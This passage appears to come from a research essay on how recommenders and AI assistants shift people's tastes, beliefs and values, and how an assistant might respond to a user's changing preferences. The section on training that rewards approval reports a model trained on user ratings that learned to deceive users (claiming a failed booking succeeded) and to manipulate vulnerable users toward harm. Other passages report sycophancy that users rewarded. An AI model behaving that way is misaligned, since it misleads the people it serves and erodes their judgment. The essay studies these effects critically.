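Much of the early work on how recommenders affect tastes used simulations. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) represented a user's tastes at time *t* as a list of numbers, *u*<sub>*t*</sub>, and each item as another list, *x*, with the item's value to the user given by *u*<sub>*t*</sub> · *x*. The recommender shows a selection, the user picks something, and their tastes shift a little. A recommender optimized for long-term engagement drove the simulated users' tastes towards a single point. One optimized only for the next choice did the same, but less strongly. When the recommender chose at random, tastes stayed more varied and drifted in the opposite direction.

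The paper also proposes a measure of how far a recommender has moved someone, which is the expected total over time of

*u*<sub>*t*</sub> · *x*<sub>*t*</sub> − *u*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>safe</sup> · *x*<sub>*t*</sub>.

Here *x*<sub>*t*</sub> is what the user picked, *u*<sub>*t*</sub> represents the tastes they developed under the recommender, and *u*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>safe</sup> represents the tastes they would have developed under a trusted alternative, such as random recommendations. If Mara values this evening's video at 9 but would have valued it at 4 under the alternative, the evening adds 5 to the total.

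These results depend on the simulation's rules, which came from earlier work on how preferences might shift. They show that a recommender can gain by changing people's preferences if those preferences shift as the rules assume. According to the paper, nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences happens in practice.

There are still few good measurements of how AI systems change people's tastes. In a 2013 laboratory study, Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues showed people a made-up prediction of how much they would like a television programme. People who saw a high prediction rated the programme higher after watching it. They may have enjoyed it more, or the prediction may have influenced only their rating. Liang and Willemsen's music experiment lasted six weeks, but its participants had chosen which genre to explore, so it provides little evidence about tastes that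 people never set out to acquire.

A platform could run a better test by adapting the cuisine experiment. It could randomly assign new users to different feeds for a few months, then give everyone the same varied feed and see whether the groups' favourites still differed.

### Beliefs and opinions

Some of the largest effects come from conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI model about something non-political. In the first two experiments, the AI models moved people by about 14 points on average, while elite competitive debaters who were paid to prepare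 moved them by 8.3 points.

The AI models' advantage seems to have come from how much they wrote. They made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

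Much of the effect may therefore be a change in people's beliefs about what a policy would do, and so in their instrumental preferences. The researchers asked only about agreement, so we can't tell from their results whether anyone's intrinsic preferences also changed.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance. They argue, reasonably, that an effect lasting for months is unlikely to come from people saying what they think researchers want to hear.

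In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any of it to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI model gave 21p more than the comparison group, while those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7p more. When the researchers offered another £1 about four and a half months later, they could detect neither effect. If the conversation had made people care much more about the charity's work, their second donations should have been higher too. But giving away part of £1 is a weak test of what someone values.

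Changes in beliefs about facts may last longer. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a short conversation with an AI model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20%, and that the reduction had not faded after two months. Costello and colleagues reported in 2026 that AI models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. So an AI system could do at least part of what the system in Bob's example does.

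People's opinions can also shift when they are only using AI to help them write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant configured to favour one side. The assistant affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

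*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, reports a similar effect in two experiments with 2,582 people. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at roughly half a point on a five-point scale. It also reports that people's views shifted even when they didn't accept the suggested text, and that warnings about bias made little difference. If so, the shift didn't come only from people believing text they had accepted. Both teams asked for opinions soon after the writing task, so neither result shows whether the change lasts.

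Some of this may be deference. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI system's answer. They changed their answer about 33% of the time when the system disagreed and 0.3% when it agreed. They could do this without any change in what they wanted. Someone who sees an assistant repeatedly suggest arguments against the death penalty may similarly take the repetition as a sign that the arguments are good.

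### Political attitudes and values

Values are harder to measure, and the nearest large experiments concern politics. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to rearrange the feeds of 1,256 users of X for seven days. Some saw fewer posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and others saw more. On a scale from 0 to 100, the first group felt 2.11 points warmer towards the other party than its control group, and the second group felt 2.48 points colder than its own. Anger and sadness also changed while people were scrolling, but the researchers found no effect on emotions in the survey after the experiment.

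In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, they gave more priority to crime and immigration. Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect. Neither change had a significant effect on which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party.

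Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry partly to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed them conservative activists, and they followed some of these accounts and kept following them after they switched the algorithm off. So the influence may have lasted because their feeds were still different, whether or not their values had changed.

This affects how to read earlier experiments from the 2020 US election, in which researchers working with Meta changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds, for example by putting posts in chronological order or showing fewer from like-minded sources. They found no detectable effects on polarisation or political attitudes. People had already been using these feeds, so the experiments could have missed effects the algorithms had before the changes. But the results are evidence against the idea that feeds influence people's politics so strongly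 that changing a feed would soon change their views.

A longer experiment also found small effects. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five new ways of ranking posts on Facebook, X and Reddit, with 9,386 participants over six months around the 2024 US election. On average, the new rankings reduced hostility between the parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100. The researchers found no effects on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence.

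If a feed's effects steadily accumulated, Stray and colleagues' experiment, which lasted several months, should have changed people more than Piccardi and colleagues' one-week experiment. There is no sign that it did, but the two teams altered feeds differently, and Stray and colleagues could not change what people saw in phone apps.

Even these outcomes only partly reflect people's values. A person who gives crime more priority may care more about safety or may just believe that crime is rising. Moral judgments are ambiguous in the same way. Sebastian Krügel and colleagues found in 2023 that ChatGPT's advice influenced whether people thought it right to sacrifice one life to save five, and that people underestimated its influence. Someone can change their mind about that case without changing how much they care about human life.

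### When training rewards approval

In the persuasion trials, the researchers instructed the AI models to persuade. The trials therefore show that AI models can change opinions, but not that ordinary training rewards them for doing so.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this second possibility in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already gone through safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Within a few rounds, the model began to encourage drug use when a user wanted encouragement, and to claim that a failed booking had succeeded.

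The researchers then made only a small minority of the simulated therapy users likely to reward harmful encouragement. Even when this minority was 2%, the model learned to recognise these users from details of their background and kept giving the others appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, often showed little sign of a problem. Extra safety training and filtering out bad conversations helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler forms of manipulation.

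Most of this behaviour pleases users rather than changing their preferences. If a user already wants to take drugs, the model gets a good rating by agreeing and gains nothing by altering what the user wants. The clearest incentive to influence users arose when they were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Williams and colleagues had the simulated users enjoy whatever they tried and give better ratings afterwards, so the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. They accept that this set-up is unrealistic. The experiment shows what training on approval can produce, but it involved no real users whose preferences could change.

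In a well-known case from April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this may have weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

Flattery can also affect what people intend to do. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. When the model was sycophantic, people became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained a model on those ratings would reward the sycophancy that made people less willing to reconcile, even without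 intending to.

The experiments measured people's intentions about particular conflicts, not whether they cared less about other people in general. Someone who refuses to apologise to a sister after one flattering conversation may still value her as much as before, and may ring her the following week.

### What developers can learn from their own products

Laboratory conversations may not resemble the ones people have at home. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, including researchers at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form distorted beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. In some of these, Claude passed firm moral judgment on someone the user knew, or wrote a whole personal message that the user seemed to send unchanged.

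Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common when people discussed relationships or lifestyle. Even a rate of one in 10,000 would mean 1,000 severe cases a day on a service with 10 million daily conversations. Conversations with more potential for this kind of harm became more common over time. Users also gave them higher approval ratings, which fits what Cheng and colleagues found.

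A developer can examine far more real conversations than outside researchers. It can find rare patterns, compare versions of its model and see which replies people rate highly. But transcripts can't show that a user's values changed, because they contain no reliable measure of what the user valued before or afterwards. They also don't show what would have happened without the assistant. If someone asks Claude whether their partner is selfish and leaves the partner a week later, they may have decided to leave before the conversation.

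The researchers therefore describe what they counted as *potential* for disempowerment. They classified the conversations automatically to protect users' privacy, so outsiders can't reread them and check the labels. The company also has a commercial interest in how its product looks, but it published the awkward result that users tended to approve of the conversations most likely to undermine their judgment. That is a reason to take the work seriously, though it would still be better if independent researchers could repeat the analysis.

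Developers could learn more by randomly assigning consenting users to different versions of a model and asking them months later what they care about. They already assign versions randomly to measure engagement, so the survey would be the main extra work.

### How long the changes last

The field experiments and trials differ a good deal in when researchers took their last measurement. None of those in the table tested whether people's intrinsic preferences had changed.

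| Study | Outcome | Length of the influence | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Use of a video app | One week | Weeks after it ended |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Opinion of social media | One writing task | Soon after the task |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, policies | Agreement with a policy | About 14 minutes | 5 to 10 months later |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | Money given to charity | About 10 minutes | About 4.5 months later |
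| Piccardi and colleagues | Warmth towards the other party | Seven days | The day after it ended |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Views on policy and current events | About seven weeks | While people were still using the assigned feed |
| Stray and colleagues | Hostility between parties | Several months | While the new rankings were still in use |

Only Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about their opinions again months after the influence had ended, and they found that most of the effect had gone. So it would be a mistake to treat a shift of 13 points measured on the day, or 0.12 standard deviations while someone is still using a feed, as a change in what that person values. The safest reading is that AI systems can change beliefs and opinions, sometimes by a lot, but that much of the change may fade when the influence stops.

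But people who use an assistant every day have many conversations with it. One conversation left an effect of 1.9 points after several months. Ten conversations would leave 19 points if these effects added up, but still only about 1.9 if each conversation just renewed the effect of the last one. Hackenburg and colleagues recommend testing whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects. Their participants also talked to an unfamiliar AI for only a few minutes, whereas Mara might have trusted her assistant for years.

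To detect a change in intrinsic preferences, researchers would have to rule out differences in belief. They could randomly assign people to one of two assistants for a year, then give both groups the same balanced information and have them spend a few months without either assistant. If the groups then agreed about the relevant facts but still wanted different things, the assistants had probably changed more than people's beliefs. Participants would need to know what they were agreeing to, since a positive result would mean the experiment had changed what some of them care about.

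## Recognising the kind of change and responding to it

A randomised trial with thousands of people could show whether an assistant changed what its users want on average. Mara's assistant has data on only one person, and it can't observe how her year would have gone without it. Its records show that she bought beef until March and has bought beans since. To respond well when something else changes, it needs some idea of why she switched.

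### What a perfect record leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked how much anyone could learn about a person's wants from behaviour alone. They imagine an observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation. This complete pattern of behaviour is the person's policy, π. The observer tries to explain it with a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a "planner" p, which covers all the reasoning, habits and mistakes that turn wants into actions. An explanation fits if

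p(R) = π.

For any reward function at all, some planner makes the explanation fit. All five explanations below, for example, predict exactly what Mara bought.

| What Mara wants | How she turns wants into purchases |
|---|---|
| Beef until March, then beans | She buys what she wants most |
| Healthy food throughout | She buys what she believes is healthiest, and in March she read a study |
| Beef throughout | She bought what she wanted until March, then gave in to pressure from friends |
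| Beans until March, then beef | She always buys what she wants least |
| Nothing in particular | She follows a fixed rule: beef until March, then beans |

The first three are the ones an assistant would like to tell apart. The fourth is absurd, but there is a general recipe for producing explanations like it. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function the way p would treat its opposite. Then

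(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

So any behaviour that fits a sensible explanation also fits one in which the person wants the exact opposite and reliably fails to get it. Watching Mara in more shops wouldn't help, because the imagined observer already knows what she would do in every shop.

A scientist would normally choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. By this measure, the last row is very simple, since the program needs only a description of what Mara does and a line stating that she wants nothing. A realistic explanation has to describe her mistakes in detail. For instance, irrelevant numbers can affect how much people will pay for things, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a realistic planner has to include that difference.

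Armstrong and Mindermann prove that some absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible, given a reasonable programming language. They conjecture that realistic explanations are more complicated, but give only informal arguments for this. The problem of opposites doesn't depend on the conjecture. However simple the true explanation is, its opposite is about as simple, because it needs only two extra minus signs.

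### Assumptions that help

People guess what others want all the time, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Developers would have to build some of these assumptions into an AI system, because it can't learn them from behaviour alone.

RLHF assumes that people mostly choose what they want. This rules out the possibility that Mara always buys what she wants least, but it also means the system treats any systematic mistake as a preference. If her usual route through the shop takes her past the beans and she never reaches the meat, the system will infer that she prefers beans.

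Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming "resource rationality" instead, meaning that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. A habit then makes sense as a way to avoid planning every meal, and a choice someone has thought about for longer is better evidence of what she wants. They think this might avoid the underdetermination problem. It does make the absurd explanations unlikely, since no shortage of time would lead Mara to buy what she wants least every week. But Mara could be using her time sensibly whether her values changed or she read a study, so an assistant can't use the assumption to tell which happened.

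Another approach is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a strong hand who calls a bet. She may want the money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and infer from his confidence that he has an even better hand. If the player were a computer program, we could check whether the program used the cards or the opponent's behaviour, provided the variable called "cards" really represented the cards.

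Mara's assistant can't inspect her brain, but it can ask her. Her answers are also behaviour, and they would equally fit a Mara who always states the opposite of what she thinks, so asking relies on the assumption that people usually try to tell the truth about themselves. That assumption is reasonable in a conversation about groceries, and it can help the assistant distinguish explanations that resource rationality can't. For example, "I read a study" and "my friends kept going on about it" point to different rows of the table.

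Questions can also influence the answers. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people judged a medical treatment differently depending on whether researchers described its results as survival or mortality rates. They also cite evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, mainly when their preferences were initially weak or uncertain. Asking Mara "Have you gone off beef because of the cruelty?" could give her a reason she didn't have. Asking "Shall I keep beef off the list?" is a safer start, and the assistant can ask what changed if she seems willing to talk about it.

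### Who should get the kidney?

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Vijay Keswani and colleagues measured how often people change their minds when nobody gives them an obvious reason to. They asked participants which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney, based on eight factors, including how many children depended on the patients, how many years of life they would gain, how long they had waited and how much they used to drink.

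Each session contained 60 pairs of patients. Six of these pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and factors in a new order so that people would be less likely to remember them. In the two easiest pairs, seven factors favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the two with the most trade-offs, each patient had four factors in their favour. The results come from the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, which were about two days apart on average.

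"Response stability" is the share of times a person gave their more common answer to a repeated pair. Someone who saw a pair ten times and chose the same patient eight times would have a stability of 0.8. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They did so more often when the choice was difficult for them, meaning that a model fitted to their other answers scored the two patients nearly equally. People who took more factors into account were also less consistent.

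People who took longer to answer were also more likely to change their answers, although this effect was modest. This complicates the idea that an AI system should give more weight to choices people have thought about for longer. People may take longer when they are torn, in which case a slow answer can be sincere and still change later.

"Model stability" measures whether someone's way of deciding seems to have changed. The researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients. They corrected for agreement by chance:

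model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models agreed on 80% of pairs and would have agreed on 50% by chance, the score would be 0.6. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). Keswani and colleagues then split people into four groups at the median of each measure.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models across sessions | People | What happened over the sessions |
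|---|---|---|---|
| More stable | More stable | 147 | They relied increasingly on the factor that mattered most to them |
| More stable | Less stable | 49 | They did the same, but started out using more factors |
| Less stable | More stable | 55 | They kept using many factors in much the same way |
| Less stable | Less stable | 153 | They kept using many factors but changed how much each one counted |

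AI models were worse at predicting the answers of the last group, the people who changed most. When the researchers trained a small neural network on each person's answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the last group than for the first. With a language model trained on everyone's answers together, the difference was 5 points. In three of four tests, predictions for the last group also got worse over time.

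A higher error rate doesn't show that anyone's moral views changed, because partly random answers would also raise it. An error rate that rises over time is better evidence of a real change, since constant randomness should produce a constant error rate. But people might also have answered more randomly in later sessions because they got bored. The model-stability measure has a similar weakness. Each session's model is based on only 60 answers, so someone who answered partly at random could seem to have new priorities every few days.

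Keswani and colleagues accept that they can't always tell moral change from noise. People who came to rely on one factor may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, in which case an AI system should probably follow their earlier answers. Or they may have worked out what they thought mattered most, in which case the later answers are better. People who kept using many factors may not have settled views yet, which suggests waiting until they do. Or they may believe that such a serious decision requires considering everything, which suggests following their present views while pointing out contradictions.

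The order of the answers could help distinguish a change of mind from random variation. Five choices of patient A followed by five of patient B give a response stability of 0.5, as do ten coin tosses that split evenly, but the first pattern looks much more like a change of mind. Comparing the two answers within each session also helps. Someone who gives the same answer twice on Monday and a different answer twice on Friday probably isn't just distracted. Neither comparison, though, would show whether new reasoning or tiredness caused the change.

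This is why the researchers want data on people's reasons as well as their choices. But when people who finished all five sessions described how they had decided, their accounts didn't fully match the models fitted to their choices. The mismatch in how much each factor mattered was largest among people with stable answers, who seemed to use few factors but reported using more. A researcher could therefore test a stated reason. For example, if a participant says she changed her answer because of how long a patient had been waiting, she should go back to her old answer when both patients have waited equally long.

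The study covered days rather than years, and its participants were not doctors and knew the patients were imaginary. But it shows that an assistant shouldn't treat one surprising order from Mara as a new preference, particularly if the choice was close.

### The standard of a good assistant

An assistant that knows why Mara changed still needs a standard for deciding how to respond. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues base this standard on the assistant's role. They suggest that a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants, or that what she wants in one setting carries over to another. It informs her hard choices without making them for her, and lets her values change, even by drift, without manipulating her. It also respects other people, so it might try to talk her out of sending an angry message, or refuse to help her hurt someone.

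Developers could train a model on people's judgments about how a good assistant behaves. They already do something similar when they ask raters whether answers are helpful and harmless, or use constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. The assistant would still learn that Mara likes cumin, but it would learn how to treat her from those judgments, so making her easier to please wouldn't count as treating her better. In the case of Alice, who banned fast food and later asked for it, raters could judge whether it was good conduct to remind her of the ban once and then place the order, without having to decide which choice reflects what she really wants.

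One objection is that "Let values grow without manipulating them" is too vague to settle whether reminding Alice respects her or pressures her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that such principles might once have been too vague to implement, but that developers can now train systems to follow human judgments about them. This seems right for ordinary cases, since people recognise good manners without being able to define them, but it is less convincing where raters disagree. Raters who see one conversation at a time would also miss an assistant that steered someone slightly in each of 300 conversations, so they would need to see a summary of the whole year.

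Another objection is that an assistant that may put Mara's values ahead of her requests could use this as an excuse to overrule her. The ideal limits this by requiring respect for her autonomy. An AI system that only maximised the satisfaction of her wants would have no such limit. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such a system gains by taking control away from a person who is less than fully rational. In their model, leaving her to make her own mistakes counts as overriding her wants, just as manipulating her does, because there is no neutral default. They acknowledge that their model leaves out mental integrity and self-determination, which a standard for assistants can include directly.

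Who should write the standard is a harder question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate it, and they expect different AI systems to follow different norms. They warn against counting every rater's judgment equally, because if most raters don't notice some kind of discrimination, the model will learn to ignore it. Developers could instead give more weight to the judgments of the people a harm affects most. For preference change, that might include people who have left controlling groups or recovered from gambling addiction. For now, developers mostly write the standards, and Mara may have no say beyond choosing which company's assistant to use.

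### Setting limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran start from the claim that any system people use for years will affect what they want. In *Constructive Alignment*, they therefore treat the way preferences form as the thing designers should govern. Their model describes each step by

(*x*<sub>*t*+1</sub>, θ<sub>*t*+1</sub>, *b*<sub>*t*+1</sub>) ~ P(· | *x*<sub>*t*</sub>, θ<sub>*t*</sub>, *b*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>, *m*<sub>*t*</sub>).

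Here *x* is the state of the world, θ is the person's preferences, *b* is her beliefs, *a* is the AI system's action, and *m* is how it presents things, such as whether the shopping app lists beans first. In the formula, all five together determine how likely each next state is. Carroll and colleagues combine beliefs and preferences in a single θ, but separating them makes it easier to tell whether Mara has new values or new information. Separating *a* from *m* also helps show whether an influence came from what the system learned or from how people designed the app.

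The system tries to improve the person's well-being as best it can estimate it, but only in ways that satisfy five constraints. Two of them limit conflict among her preferences and dissatisfaction afterwards. A third limits how far the system may move her preferences from where they would have been under some baseline policy, π<sub>0</sub>:

Σ Δ(*t*) ≤ B, where Δ(*t*) is the distance between her expected preferences at time *t* under the system's policy and under π<sub>0</sub>.

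Suppose a single number measures how strongly Mara prefers beans to beef. Under the baseline it would stay at 0, but with her assistant it reaches 1, 2 and 3 in successive months. The total influence is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, so a budget B of 5 would rule out this much influence.

As written, the constraint penalises good information for having a lasting effect. If the assistant tells Mara about a sound study and her preference moves permanently by 1, that change uses 1 unit of the budget every month, so the total exceeds the budget in the sixth. Kanwal and Tran also cap Δ(*t*), which limits how far she is from the baseline at any moment, although they describe it as a limit on speed. Designers could avoid both problems by counting only each month's change in the distance, and by exempting changes that come from correcting a false belief.

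The fourth constraint, epistemic integrity, forbids the system from doing anything expected to make a person less accurate in any belief that affects what they want. Mara's assistant could not exaggerate the risk of meat to help her resist bacon. Nor could it tell her only about the 12% study if her own risk is 3%, because her estimate would go from 1 point too low to 9 points too high. Under the fifth constraint, the less certain the system is about what Mara wants, the more it should keep her options open. That favours suggesting a month without meat over suggesting a year's subscription to vegetarian meal kits.

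Critics could object that this is as vague as the ideal of a good assistant, despite its formal notation. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure preferences, how much influence to allow and which baseline to use. They also concede that a baseline of how people would develop if the system did nothing can protect a harmful course, such as an addiction. For education, they suggest using a human tutor as the baseline. They reply that they are offering a starting point, and that designers already make these choices but usually leave them hidden. If designers publish a budget for influence, users and regulators can dispute it.

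The constraints on how Mara's preferences develop may also sound more paternalistic than they are, since they limit what the system may do to her and, apart from the limit on inner conflict, give it no particular values to promote. The larger worry is that a company could set its own limits and then measure its own compliance. Nobody can observe θ directly, so two companies with different assumptions about Mara's mistakes could calculate different amounts of influence from the same record. Outside researchers could check the system's influence on large groups by randomly assigning people to the system or the baseline, but they couldn't check its influence on Mara alone.

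The two proposals can work together. Standards for a good assistant are more useful for judging a particular conversation, while limits on influence could catch slow steering that isn't visible in any single conversation.

### Six responses to the same shopping list

In all six of Mara's histories, her assistant should order beans tonight, because she wants them. But it should behave differently in the conversations around the order, depending on the history.

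| Why she stopped | Ask | Tell | Offer | Refrain from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She read about a health risk | Would she want meat again if the risk were small? | The best overall estimate, and any later correction | A summary of the evidence on each side | Hiding reassuring findings |
| She lost the taste for it | What does she enjoy now, and does she miss anything? | That her taste may change again | Unfamiliar dishes, and meat again if she is curious | Treating one month's taste as permanent |
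| She thought about pigs | How far does her conclusion go? Does it cover fish? | Any fact her argument gets wrong | The best objection, or another talk on a different day | Reopening the question until she gives a different answer |
| She joined a community to change her values | What does she hope to become, and what should happen if she lapses? | When the next step will be hard to undo | Recipes, reminders and a date to review the attempt | Enforcing values she hasn't acquired yet |
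| Her shop stopped selling it | Would she buy it if she could? | Where else she can get it, and at what price | Both meat and beans | Taking her silence as proof that she never wanted it |
| An advertising campaign put her off | Did she notice the campaign, and does she mind its effect? | Who paid for it, and when her orders changed | A way to block the adverts | Running a hidden campaign in the other direction |

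The reason matters most when circumstances change. For example, news that the meat counter has reopened is most useful to Mara if she stopped buying meat because she couldn't get it. A short note of her reason, in her own words, would help the assistant recognise which news matters to her. She should be able to read and correct the note, since her reasons may change even if her orders don't.

When the assistant doesn't know the reason, it can often find a response that is acceptable in every case. Mentioning once that the counter has reopened would do little harm even if Mara had joined the community, because she could ignore it. This wouldn't be true of every product. A message about a new wine shop could do real harm if she had given up wine because she was drinking too much, so the assistant should find out more before mentioning one.

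Advertising is the most delicate case if the company that makes the assistant sold the adverts. Telling Mara about the campaign would then not be enough, and the company should also stop using the assistant to influence her without her knowledge. Even if the company had nothing to do with the campaign, the assistant shouldn't try to restore her old taste for meat, because she may be happy with her new taste once she knows where it came from.

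Most people wouldn't want to answer these questions every time they buy a different brand of pasta. Kanwal and Tran argue that the demands on a system should grow with its influence, and the amount it asks users could grow in the same way. The assistant wouldn't need Mara to explain a week of beans, but it should have a longer conversation with her if she asked it to cancel her lease and move her belongings to the community.

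### When one change leads to another

A change in preference often has several causes, one after another. Suppose Mara reads in the newspaper that the farm supplying her shop keeps its pigs in narrow crates. The article makes her think about her dog, and she concludes that it is wrong to kill pigs for food however they live. She still loves bacon, so she starts having breakfast with the vegetarian community, hoping to lose her taste for it. Six months later, the newspaper admits that it named the wrong farm, and that the farm supplying her shop keeps its pigs outdoors.

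Say that bacon was originally worth 8 to her and a bean breakfast is worth 6. While she believed the article, she counted the crates as a loss of 5, which brought bacon down to 3. What the correction does to her preference depends on how much of the rest has lasted:

- If only the crates ever really bothered her, bacon is worth 8 again and she should want it back.
- If she still objects to killing pigs and counts that as a loss of 4, bacon is worth 4 and she should stay with beans.
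- If she has dropped that objection but six months of breakfasts have reduced her enjoyment of bacon to 5, she should also stay with beans, though she would no longer have a moral reason to.

Her orders over the six months fit all three. As with the retracted health study, the assistant should tell her about the correction and ask whether it makes a difference before putting bacon back on the list.

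The assistant might have a reason to keep quiet, because Mara asked for help in changing and the news could weaken her resolve. Kanwal and Tran's rule about beliefs would allow this, since saying nothing leaves her no more mistaken than she was. But if a good assistant's job is to help her make an informed choice, it can't protect her new values by leaving her with a false belief about how she came to them. It could have asked at the start whether she wanted to hear about corrections during her trial, and most people would probably say yes.

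She may not know which of the three descriptions fits her. Her horror at the crates and her thoughts about the dog came within the same few days, and she may never have asked herself whether she would object to killing a pig that had lived well. The assistant can ask her now. It can keep ordering beans until she answers, and she doesn't have to answer right away.
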